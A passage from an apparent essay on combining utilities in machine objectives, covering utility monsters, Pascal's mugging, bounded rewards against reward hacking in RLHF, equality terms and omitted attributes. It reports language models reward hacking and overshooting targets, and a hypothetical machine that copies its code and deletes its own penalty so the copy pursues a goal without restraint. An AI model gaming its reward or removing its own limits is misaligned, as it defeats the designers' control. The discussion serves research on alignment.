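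Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The instrument is exactly right 99 per cent of the time. In the other 1 per cent of cases it produces pure noise, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000 and is unrelated to the true value. A noisy reading reveals nothing, so the best estimate in that case is 0. The expected true value V, given a reading r, is therefore r multiplied by the chance that the reading is exact:

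E[V given r] = r · 0.99φ(r) / (0.99φ(r) + 0.01φ(r/1,000)/1,000),

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution.

| Reading | Chance that it is exact | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.99% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 97% | 3.88 |
| 5 | 27% | 1.35 |
| 6 | 0.15% | 0.01 |
| 10 | practically zero | practically zero |

True values above 5 are so rare that a reading that high is more likely to come from noise. The corrected value peaks at about 3.9 and then falls, so the planner would rank an option with a reading of 4 above one with a reading of 10. No concave transform or cap could produce that ranking, because neither reverses the order of two readings.

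The correction has another advantage over bending the curve arbitrarily, because the planner still maximises expected total utility and changes only its beliefs about the terms in that total. It therefore keeps the consistency between the whole objective and its parts that Sawin defended in the same discussion, and it sacrifices no expected welfare if its assumptions about errors are right.

The result depends heavily on those assumptions. Suppose one true value in a thousand comes from a distribution as wide as the noise, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A very large reading then has about a 9 per cent chance of being exact, so the estimated true value is about 90 for a reading of 1,000 and about 90,000 for a reading of a million. The estimate no longer has a ceiling, and the utility monster problem returns, with the monster counted at about a tenth of its apparent utility. As with heavy-tailed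 error in reward models, the answer depends on whether extreme true values or extreme errors are more common. Wei Dai raised a related objection to jimrandomh's whole project, doubting that anyone could choose an error-resistant approximation without first knowing the true utility function or how likely the various errors are.

Sawin also advised investigating large readings. In the first version of the example, this helps only up to a point. If the alternative is known to be worth 2, a perfect check of the instrument is worth about 0.002 for a reading of 3, 0.8 for a reading of 5, and almost nothing for a reading of 10, which is almost certainly noise. But a planner that is unsure of its own error model has more reason to check extreme readings, because they are the ones that could show the model is wrong. In the post itself, jimrandomh made a similar suggestion, which was to add utilities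 as usual within a narrow range and, outside it, switch to another rule or ask people to clarify.

### Pascal's mugging

Extreme utilities can also come from promises. In Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Nick Bostrom later turned into a dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. The mugger answers that, for any chance above zero that he will keep his promise, some finite reward would make the deal worthwhile, and he eventually offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal maximises expected utility and his utility has no upper limit, he hands over the wallet.

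Suppose the wallet is worth one point and Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the mugger will keep the promise. Without any transform, the mugger must promise more than a billion points. If Pascal takes square roots, the promise must exceed a billion billion, which takes only nine more zeros to write. If he takes natural logarithms, the mugger needs a number with more than 434 million digits. The mugger can still promise that much, because mathematicians have notations that express far larger numbers in a few symbols, and Yudkowsky's mugger uses one of them.

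A hard bound stops the mugger. If Pascal's utility can't exceed a million points and his wallet is worth one point, he keeps the wallet, because a one-in-a-billion chance of anything is worth at most a thousandth of a point. But a mugger can still persuade him if he thinks the mugger has a better than one-in-a-million chance of keeping the promise. Lowering the bound protects him from more muggers but also makes him less able to care about large stakes that are real.

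The bound must also apply to the right quantity. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. Pascal needs a limit on how bad the total can be, because the mugger could get around a limit on each person's utility by adding more people. In the ten-person example, the others need a limit on the monster's own utility, because flattening the total doesn't change which division scores highest. A machine that should resist both utility monsters and muggers needs both limits.

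Pascal could keep an unlimited utility function and correct his beliefs instead, much as Sawin proposed. He would treat a promise like a measurement and trust it less the larger it is. Bigger promises then make the deal worse, provided the chance that the mugger will deliver falls faster than the reward grows. If that chance falls more slowly, the mugger can still persuade Pascal with a large enough promise.

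### Recklessness or timidity

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that blocking the mugger has a drawback. In the paper's story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years but works only with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by a tenth of a per cent, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its owner dies that night.

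Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. A timid theory sometimes permits refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Beckstead and Thomas concentrate on the choice between recklessness and timidity. Anyone who maximises expected value is reckless if value is unbounded and timid if it is bounded.

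The shape of the curve determines how many trades a person accepts:

- With a square root, each trade multiplies the value of the ticket by about 3.16, so the person accepts all 50,000.
- With a logarithm, the person stops after about 1,000 trades, when the ticket has a 37 per cent chance of working. A cleverer devil could square the number of years each time, starting from ten, and the person would never stop.
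- With a bounded curve such as n/(n + 100), where n is the number of years, the person makes five trades and keeps a ticket for 100,000 years that works with probability 0.995. They would refuse any further cut of a tenth of a per cent, even for an unlimited number of years.

A concave curve is therefore not enough to avoid recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas add that giving priority to the badly off, or counting equality as a further good, doesn't automatically bound value either.

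A bounded curve makes a person almost indifferent to further gains near the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads brings ten billion years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If ten billion years is already close enough to the maximum, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years, and the first gamble is better.

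They also give an argument against timidity that starts from a lower level. Suppose a device has a 10 per cent chance of being activated, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer modifies it so that, when activated, it saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 lives the rest of the time. This is surely an improvement. The engineer keeps modifying the device, each time multiplying the larger figure by ten and subtracting one life from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the device has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A theory timid enough to rank the final device no higher than the original must reject at least one of the changes.

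When the bound applies to the total value of the world, the world's position on the curve also depends on facts that nobody can influence. If wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the total may already be near its maximum, and then rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would add almost nothing. The arbitrary zero affects these decisions just as it affected the monster's share in the ten-person example, but here the starting point includes the whole history of the universe.

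A bounded measure of value can still favour a plan that is very unlikely to help. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report that the past was equally good, though an unlikely conspiracy theory holds that it was horrible. Suppose the value of the world is 1 − e^(−G), where G is 20 if the historians are right and 1 if the theory is. If the theory has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, a plan that helps 1 per cent of the population only if the theory is true has almost twice the expected value of a plan that gives everyone the same help only if the historians are right. This is because, if the historians are right, the world's value is already so close to its upper bound that the help adds very little.

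Recklessness also has serious problems. It means preferring any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Another problem is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected utility is infinite, so the gamble is better than every prize it could pay, and someone who had won a prize would always trade it for another turn.

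*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) replies to Beckstead and Thomas that people can stop using formal decision theory when huge values make it give bad results, since humanity managed without it for most of history. A person can reasonably do this, but a machine that maximises a formula needs instructions about when to stop. One attempt to supply them is jimrandomh's narrow range, outside which the machine asks humans for help.

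When an objective covers a limited task, the problems caused by timidity seem easier to contain than those caused by recklessness, because the designer can set the ceiling above anything the task should involve. That is much harder when the objective covers the whole future. Bounding suffering is especially hard to defend at any scale. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that further years of bad life become less bad, and Chappell's example of a monster in agony depends on the same doubt.

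### Target levels

Pihlakas, one of the researchers behind the BioBlue tests, proposes training machines on target levels as well as diminishing returns. Living things keep their temperature, hunger and many other quantities within a healthy range, a process that biologists call homeostasis. Too much of any of them is harmful in itself, not merely because it uses up resources. A simple reward for a machine with several such goals is

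reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the weight of goal i. Squaring makes one large miss worse than several small ones. Missing one target by 10 costs 100 points, while missing two by 5 each costs 50. For goals without a natural stopping point, such as saving money, Pihlakas proposes concave rewards, typically logarithms, so that the machine turns to other goals as the gains shrink.

Suppose the planner in the ten-person example replaces the original utilities with this formula and sets everyone's target at 20 units. With equal weights, all ten get 10 units. If the monster's weight rises to 100, it gets 19.9 units and the others get 8.9 each. Even with an infinite weight, it would get no more than 20, so the target limits how much the others can lose from an error in the weight.

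It doesn't protect them from an error in the target. With equal weights again, a monster whose target is 100 gets 82 units and leaves 2 for each of the others. If its target is 200, it gets everything. Pihlakas acknowledges that badly set targets are a risk, and that an adversary could manipulate a machine by pushing one of its measurements far from the target.

The squared penalty also has no lower limit. A goal that is 1,000 units short of its target gains 100 times as much from the next unit as a goal with the same weight that is 10 units short. A sensor that reads far too low can therefore create a utility monster by exaggerating a need, although one that reads too high can't do so by exaggerating pleasure. Pihlakas notes that the penalties for missing targets will often outweigh the logarithmic rewards. This is deliberate, because urgent needs should come first, but it makes the objective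 sensitive to false alarms.

One reader objected that a machine with a modest goal may still create another machine that pursues the goal without restraint. An AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, with a small penalty for effort, won't build a fortress around the bin to make theft a little less likely. But it could copy its own code, delete the penalty, and let the copy build the fortress. Pihlakas replied that the copy would use resources and could interfere with the machine's many other goals. He added that target levels are necessary but not sufficient for a safe design.

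This reply works only as far as the other goals cover whatever the helper might damage. A machine whose reward peaks at exactly 100 paperclips can always become more confident that it has exactly 100, going from 99.99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent and beyond, and each step raises its expected reward a little. Pihlakas sees the same danger in safety checks, which could consume unlimited resources unless they too have diminishing returns. Another reader thought the approach promising for machines of roughly human ability that can't make large numbers of copies of themselves. Pihlakas also worries that, among more capable machines, those with unbounded goals might gain more power and come to dominate the moderate ones.

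Training a machine to follow such a formula is a separate problem. In BioBlue, language models pushed quantities far past their targets despite heavy penalties.

### Bounded rewards in language-model training

Developers of language models have bent reward curves for a more practical reason: a model that pursues very high scores often stops writing good answers. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced the learned reward r with

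u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_ref is the reward of a reference answer that is good enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person prefers the new answer to the reference. The transformed reward rises almost linearly below the reference and levels off above it, approaching an upper limit of zero.

Suppose one answer beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. If the KL penalty has a weight of 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. This seems right if the reference is already good, since a person would hardly notice the difference between the two answers and it may be an error in the reward model.

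The transform also makes it harder for one quality to compensate for another. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. Their raw rewards have the same total, so training favours neither. With the same penalty weight of 1, the transformed rewards favour the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. Wang and colleagues found that, at every strength of the KL penalty they tried, the method improved models trained to be both helpful and harmless.

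They had to choose a zero point for the rewards, because pairwise choices determine only the differences between the rewards of answers to the same question. For harmlessness, they set zero at the reward for variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they set it at an estimate of the 85th percentile of the original model's scores.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the preference probability itself, σ(r − r_ref), as the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. They recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. They trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with several versions of the reward and used another language model to compare its answers with those it gave before this training. The scores below are adjusted for answer length.

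| Reward used in training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the reward minus the reference | 70.8% |

Clipping failed, which shows that limits alone aren't enough. It probably failed because its limits depended on the running mean, which rises as the model learns to earn higher rewards, so the limits rose too. When Fu and colleagues used a fixed ceiling instead, lower ceilings reduced the damage. Standardising the reward, a rescaling that equalises variance, did no better than leaving it unchanged.

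Bounding helps less in general than these results suggest. The comparison used a very weak KL penalty, and Fu and colleagues found in a separate test that strengthening it also improved the win rate. The sigmoid prevented collapse in Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with the raw reward either. The benefit was also smaller under GRPO, which doesn't use a critic (a network that predicts future reward). This supports their explanation that large rewards mainly disrupt the critic. They acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve a model's best performance during training and mostly keeps the model from getting worse afterwards.

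More recent work bounds each part of a reward before adding them up. Many developers now score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model judges one by one. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found that the judge's scores differ much more between good and bad answers on some criteria than on others, so criteria with equal weights have unequal influence. Suppose one answer is better on two criteria by 5 points each and another is better on a third by 30. The second answer gets the higher raw sum, although it is better on only one criterion.

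Fan and colleagues rescaled the criteria to have equal influence, with the correct labels available, and the scores became less accurate. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups of answers that the scores ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent. Part of the reason is that when the judge can barely assess a criterion, the gap between its scores for good and bad answers is small, and dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's random errors.

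Fan and colleagues clip the scores instead. They sort all the scores for a group of answers, split them into a low cluster and a high cluster, and use the median of each as the lower and upper limits. If the limits were 8 points apart in the example above, the 30-point advantage would shrink to at most 8. The two 5-point advantages could stay the same, and the better answer would then win. Clipping raised the share of correct rankings to 77.2 per cent.

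They also used each kind of score to train a writing model. Its score on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with a sigmoid and 52.2 with clipping. The advantage of clipping is less clear with a better judge. With Qwen3.6-27B, replacing raw scores with clipped ones raised the share of correct rankings from 84.9 to 85.4 per cent on one set of questions and lowered it from 81.6 to 81.0 per cent on another.

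Bounding every criterion doesn't stop several minor ones from outweighing a major one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model can miss a critical requirement and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, even when each criterion earns either 0 or 1. If the critical requirement has a weight of 5 and ten easy ones have a weight of 1 each, an answer that meets only the easy ones scores twice as much as an answer that meets only the critical one.

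*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by reducing the weight of criteria that the model already meets. It multiplies each criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)², where P is the degree to which the model's best current answers satisfy that criterion. A criterion that is 40 per cent satisfied therefore gets a multiplier 36 times as large as one that is 90 per cent satisfied. This produces diminishing returns during training without changing the scores themselves. Across three models and six benchmarks, the better of the method's two versions beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points. But the method may share a weakness with Pihlakas's squared penalty, because a criterion that the judge wrongly scores as unmet will gain weight.

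Flattening a reward near the top also discards information, as the ceiling does in Beckstead and Thomas's coin toss. Little is lost if the reward model makes most of its harmful errors among the best answers, as in *Chasing the Tail*, because the differences in reward between those answers are then mostly noise. With a better reward model, the same flattening would lose more, because the language model could have learned from those differences.

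## Adding equality and other values as separate terms

A designer can also leave every utility curve as it is and put a second value into the objective beside the total. Equality is the obvious candidate, since unequal shares are much of what troubles people in Nozick's case. (Utility in this section measures experienced welfare, except in the last two parts, where it stands for whatever a designer values.)

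### The argument for a second value

*The Equality Objection*, part of an online introduction to utilitarianism, explains that utilitarians favour fairly equal shares in practice largely because most goods bring less benefit to people who already have plenty. That reason does not apply to a utility monster whose marginal utility never falls. In the LessWrong post *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, Ghatanathoah (2012) suggests that if the monster's claim to resources still seems wrong, equality may be valuable in itself.

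Ghatanathoah uses "equality" to mean equality of utility, not of money, and counts length of life as part of a person's utility, since otherwise a planner could make a society more equal by killing the poor.

Equality is hard to combine with total utility. A planner who cared only about equality would be indifferent between a world where everyone has 10 points of utility and one where everyone has 100. A planner who put equality first and used the total only to break ties would harm everyone if the best-off lost slightly more than the rest. Trading the two values off at a fixed rate also fails, because a monster that gains enough utility from each unit of resources can always outweigh perfect equality.

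Ghatanathoah therefore proposes giving total utility and equality diminishing returns relative to each other. Raising the total matters more when people are equal but poor, and equality matters more when they are rich but unequal. A world with a very efficient tyrant might still be better than one with a mediocre monster that shares. But that world would improve if the tyrant shared too, so Ghatanathoah concludes that the best outcome always has the monster sharing.

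### Weighting the total by the Gini coefficient

Testing this claim requires a measure of equality. One commenter on *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* suggested "average * gini", after the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. For n people with mean utility m, it is

G = Σ|uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2n²m),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of people. G is 0 when everyone has the same utility. It is 0.9 when one person out of ten has everything. Multiplying by G would reward inequality, so the commenter presumably meant 1 − G. With a fixed population, the average and the total lead to the same division, and for ten people the total times 1 − G equals

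(19u₁ + 17u₂ + 15u₃ + … + 3u₉ + u₁₀)/10,

where u₁ belongs to the worst-off person and u₁₀ to the best-off. The worst-off person therefore counts 19 times as much as the best-off. (Maximin, a rule that looks only at the worst-off, goes further still.)

In the ten-person example at slope 5, this objective gives everyone the same utility, 32.2 points. The monster needs only 6.4 units to reach that level, and the others get 10.4 each. While the monster is best off, its weight is 1 and the others' average weight is 11, so the planner treats its slope as 5/11 and takes units away. Once the monster falls below the others, its weight rises to 19 and their average falls to 9, so the planner gives units back. The objective therefore equalizes utility for every slope between about 0.9 and 16.7.

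At steeper slopes the monster gets more than anyone else. Dividing a slope of 100 by 11 still leaves 9.1, so the monster gets 97 units and each ordinary person gets 0.3, worth 5.5 points. That is more than the half point they get under the plain sum, but far less than the 33 points they could have had.

The protection grows with the population, because with n people the planner divides the slope of a best-off monster by n + 1. In a group of 1,000 with ten units per person, even a monster of slope 100 ends up level with everyone else. Under a plain sum, the number of other people makes no difference.

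However, an equality term can also increase a monster's share. If the monster's utility is 5y − 500, it is in misery whatever it receives, so its weight is always 19. The planner then gives it 98 units, compared with 91 under the plain sum, and each ordinary person's share falls from 1 unit to 0.2. People who accept Chappell's claim that the suffering being should come first may count this in the formula's favour, but a designer who wanted to stop any one being from taking nearly everything would not.

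### Diminishing returns for the total

Weighting by the Gini coefficient doesn't quite follow Ghatanathoah's proposal, because the total still has constant returns. A simple objective that gives it diminishing returns is

log(total) + 5(1 − G),

with a natural logarithm. The table compares the two objectives.

| Slope s | Monster's units, total × (1 − G) | Each ordinary person's utility | Monster's units, log(total) + 5(1 − G) | Each ordinary person's utility |
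|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4 | 32.2 | 6.4 | 32.2 |
| 20 | 31.9 | 27.5 | 1.7 | 33.1 |
| 100 | 97.3 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 33.3 |
| 290 | 99.7 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 33.3 |
| 310 | 99.7 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.97 | 0.6 | 99.99 | 0.3 |

The logarithmic objective keeps the monster from taking nearly everything until a much higher slope, but then the allocation changes abruptly. At slope 300, equal utilities total 333 and score log(333) + 5, or 10.81. Giving the monster everything yields a total of 30,000 and scores log(30,000) + 0.5, which is also 10.81. As the slope passes that point, the monster's share jumps from about a tenth of a unit to nearly all 100. A planner who misread a slope of 290 as 310 would cut every ordinary person's utility from 33 points to 1.

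The logarithm does allow a smaller weight to protect equality. If a planner instead adds the plain total to 1,000 × (1 − G), the monster wins once its slope passes about 12, and increasing the weight on equality from 1,000 to a million raises that threshold only to about 9,000. With the logarithm, doubling the weight from 5 to 10 raises the threshold from 300 to about 27,000.

Above the threshold the monster still shares, as Ghatanathoah predicts. Each ordinary person gets roughly 900/s² units, which at slope 1,000 is less than a thousandth of a unit. But the plain sum also leaves them a little, because the square root curve starts steeply, so a curve that starts less steeply makes a more informative test. If an ordinary person's utility is 10(√(x + 1) − 1), the first small amount they receive is worth only 5 points per unit. Under the plain sum the monster takes everything from slope 5 upwards.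 Under the logarithmic objective it takes everything above a slope of about 220, and moving even a small amount to anyone else lowers the score. The claim that sharing is always better is therefore false for this objective, although the monster has to be far more efficient than under the plain sum before the claim fails.

The claim can hold with a different equality term. Statisticians often multiply the Gini coefficient by n/(n − 1), so that it reaches 1 when one person has everything. With ten people, this reduces the weight of the best-off person from 1 to 0. If G* is the corrected coefficient, then log(total) + log(1 − G*) gives both values diminishing returns. While the monster is ahead of nine equal neighbours, this expression simplifies to the logarithm of ten times one neighbour's utility. The monster's own utility cancels out, so the planner keeps taking units from it until all ten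 have equal utility, whatever the monster's slope. Because the expression ignores the monster's gains, at slope 1,000 the ten people end up with 333 points between them when they could have had about 100,000.

### How much weight, and among whom

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) calls such views Pluralist Egalitarian because they count both equality and the sum of benefits as good. He compares everyone having 150 with half the people having 199 and half 200. Most pluralists would prefer the second outcome, since it contains much more utility and hardly any inequality. But they would prefer everyone having 150 to half having 101 and half 200. Parfit then replaces the 101 with N and asks how large N must be before the unequal outcome is better. He thinks we may find this hard to answer for values between about 120 and 150.

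A formula gives an answer to it. The unequal outcome is better when N is above 133 under the total times 1 − G, and when N is above 169 under the logarithmic objective with a weight of 5. Both formulas match most pluralists' judgments about the easy cases, so those cases can't settle which formula is right. Parfit concludes that we have "no principled way to assess their relative importance", and can only say that a particular decision seems right. A designer still has to choose a weight for equality, and could choose the wrong one.

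The designer must also decide whose utilities to compare. Parfit imagines a world whose two halves have never heard of each other, where people in one half have a utility of 100 and people in the other have 200. If inequality is bad in itself, it is bad here, even though nobody in one half can envy or dominate anyone in the other. He adds that on this view it should also be bad that Inca peasants or Stone Age hunters were worse off than we are.

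Including the dead when measuring inequality can undo the correction. If the planner computes the Gini coefficient over the ten living people and 990 dead people who all had more utility than the monster, the living occupy the bottom ten places out of 1,000, where the weights range from 1,981 to 1,999. Because these weights are nearly equal, the planner maximizes something close to a plain sum, and the monster of slope 5 gets 91 units again. If the dead had all been worse off than the living, including them would have changed nothing.

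The Gini coefficient also conflicts with how some egalitarians understand inequality. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, compares a society where some people are at 20 and others at 10 with one where they are at 2,000 and 1,000. The second may be better overall, but he finds it hard to deny that its inequality is worse, because the gap is 1,000 instead of 10. The coefficient is the same in both, because it measures gaps relative to the mean.

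### Levelling down

The best-known objection to valuing equality for its own sake is that a planner can increase equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Temkin's example is a world where half the people are blind. Blinding the other half would make everyone equal, and many people find it abominable to say that this would improve the world in even one respect.

He traces the objection to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that an outcome can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. He thinks the principle is attractive but wrong. One of his counterexamples is Parfit's non-identity problem, in which a reckless policy leaves future generations with poorer lives but also changes which people are born, so nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Another is that an outcome can be worse because people don't fare in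 proportion to what they deserve, even if it is worse for nobody. Someone who rejects the Slogan can say that undeserved inequality is bad because it is unfair, and still think it would be monstrous to blind anybody. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit agrees that the objection is not decisive, though he thinks it has considerable force.

Temkin's reply protects the claim that levelling down is better in one respect. For a machine, it matters whether levelling down ever raises the whole score, and the two objectives differ on this. Suppose the monster already has its 91 units at slope 5, the others have 1 each, and the planner can destroy units but not move them between people. Under the total times 1 − G, every person has a positive weight, so destroying the monster's units always lowers the score. Under log(total) + 5(1 − G), destroying 89 of them brings everyone down to 10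 points and raises the score from 7.6 to 9.6. The planner would choose this levelling unless the monster's utility were above about 8,450.

Reducing the weight on equality from 5 to 1.1 removes any reason to destroy the monster's units in this example. It also removes nearly all the protection against a steep monster, which would get 99.9 units at slope 100. A designer who wants a strong equality term of this form must therefore add a separate rule against waste or accept that the machine will sometimes destroy things to increase equality.

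### A monster made of many minds

A commenter on Ghatanathoah's post described a monster whose brain runs 10⁴⁰ separate processes, each as intelligent as a human. The monster can run more of them as it eats more people. If each process counts as a person, equality also favours feeding the monster.

The ten-person example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the monster of slope 5 consists of 991 minds that share its 5y points equally. Every division of the stock produces the same total as before, so a plain sum still gives the monster 91 units. With the Gini weighting, the planner gives it 6.4 units if it is one mind and 99.98 if it is 991. Even with the whole stock, each of the 991 minds would have only half a point, so equality requires bringing the nine ordinary people down to that level.

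Ghatanathoah replied that such a creature is a crowd of people piloting a giant robot, not a utility monster. Feeding it would mean killing existing people to create new ones, and other values, such as a special concern for people who already exist, might forbid that. The victims would also have much shorter lives than the minds that replaced them, which is itself an inequality. Another commenter objected that an ethical theory has a problem if it depends on what counts as a distinct individual, since there could be a continuous series of cases between a crowd in a robot and a single merged mind. Ghatanathoah suggested counting utility functions instead of individuals, but admitted that two people would then count once after merging and twice after splitting again.

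I find no way around this objection within the equality term itself.

A designer must list the individuals before computing a Gini coefficient, and for minds that can merge, split or run in parallel, the choice of list determines the outcome.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a political version of the problem. If a government pays every citizen the same basic income and digital minds can multiply quickly, the payment will fall below what a human needs to survive. Paying according to benefit would be worse for humans, because digital minds are much cheaper to keep alive. Mathers answers that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few citizens consider this discrimination against everyone else.

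His reply works if the goal is equal welfare. Suppose nine humans with utility 10√x share 100 units with 991 digital minds that have utility 100√x. Equal payments give everyone 0.1 units. Equal welfare gives each human 5.3 units and each digital mind 0.05, because the minds need fewer units to reach the same welfare. But maximizing the total times 1 − G gives each human only 0.004 units. When the efficient minds make up almost the whole population, the humans' average weight is only about twice the minds', which is too little to offset a tenfold difference in efficiency.

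### Values left off the list

Ghatanathoah expected equality to be only one of several additions, and also mentioned average utility, the number of worthwhile lives and the interests of people who already exist, all with diminishing returns relative to one another. Each addition protects something that the others neglect, so a value that nobody thought to add may go unprotected.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically what can happen when a machine's objective omits some of what people value. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and improving any of them uses up part of a shared budget. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The machine's objective includes only some of the attributes and rises whenever one of those improves. If the machine settles on a state that maximises this objective, every omitted attribute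 will be at its lowest level.

To prove this, suppose the machine's score were at its maximum while an omitted attribute was still above its minimum. The machine could reduce that attribute slightly without lowering its score, and use the freed budget to increase an attribute that the objective includes. This would raise the score, so it could not have been at its maximum.

In the ten-person example, a planner whose objective leaves out one ordinary person gives that person nothing, whatever the slope. The theorem also holds for any continuous objective that rises with each listed attribute, so giving the listed values diminishing returns helps keep them from being sacrificed for one another but doesn't protect values left off the list.

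Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The system then keeps increasing revenue and engagement until they reach 7.1 and the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1.

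In this example, the final total rises with the number of attributes the objective mentions: 10 for one, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. A third term would therefore have left the designers better off than when they started, even though the fourth attribute would still have fallen to zero.

The harm from omitting an attribute depends on how low that attribute can go. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, where true value is x + y and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both at 3.32. If beauty can't fall below zero, a machine that maximises happiness alone raises it to 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the machine will reduce it that far to raise happiness to 4.32, and the total drops to −5.7.

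Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this. Its condition is that, for any given level of true value, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete objective leads to arbitrarily bad results, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

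Neth accepts the theorem about omitted attributes but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation of when they matter. The condition is too weak, because meeting it doesn't guarantee that an actual machine will do harm. For example, if beauty can't fall below zero and happiness and beauty both start at 2, maximising happiness raises their total from 4 to 4.25. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every measure of true value that has a lower limit. Passing the total, x + y, through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 violates compactness, yet the machine still sacrifices beauty for happiness, so bounding true value doesn't make omissions harmless.

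He offers two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every truly best state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. The machine then can't end in a best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The machine will then do more harm than doing nothing would. Neither condition requires a unit of value, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states.

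Whether Actual Balance holds in the ten-person example depends on what the designer values. Suppose everyone starts with ten units, the slope is 5, and the planner's list leaves out one ordinary person. If the designer values only the total, the omission does little harm. The omitted person gets nothing, but the total still rises from 335 to 540, 5 points below the maximum. If the designer instead values the total times 1 − G, the equal split scores 318, and a planner who applies that formula to only the other nine people lowers the score for all ten to 276.

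### Revising the list

If no fixed list is complete, the designer might keep changing the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value it adds per unit of budget. At the start of the recommendation example, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two attributes each have 0.07, so an objective that mentions only revenue and engagement works well until all four sensitivities are equal. They prove that the process reaches the best state if the designer repeatedly gives the machine an objective made up of the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds everything else constant.

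Neth objects that this requires the designer to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and hence true value itself. A designer who could do this would hardly need an incomplete objective. Some engineers use several objectives at once and require the machine to do well on each. This fails for a similar reason, since the objectives can all omit the same thing.

His more modest suggestion is to run the machine on the best available objective, stop it when things start getting worse, and try to write a better one. The designer then has to know only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult because harm may appear late or come from something other than the machine. The machine must also allow people to switch it off. In the recommendation example, someone who watched the total would stop the system near 20, but someone who watched only revenue and engagement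 would see both improve while the total fell to 14.1.

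## Replacing the sum with another rule of combination

A designer who has decided which values to include still has to combine them, and the formula need not be a sum. A machine could look only at the worst-off person, multiply utilities instead of adding them, or let any person or standard veto an option. (Utility in this section measures preference, except in the part on the worst-off person, where it measures experienced welfare.)

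### The worst-off person

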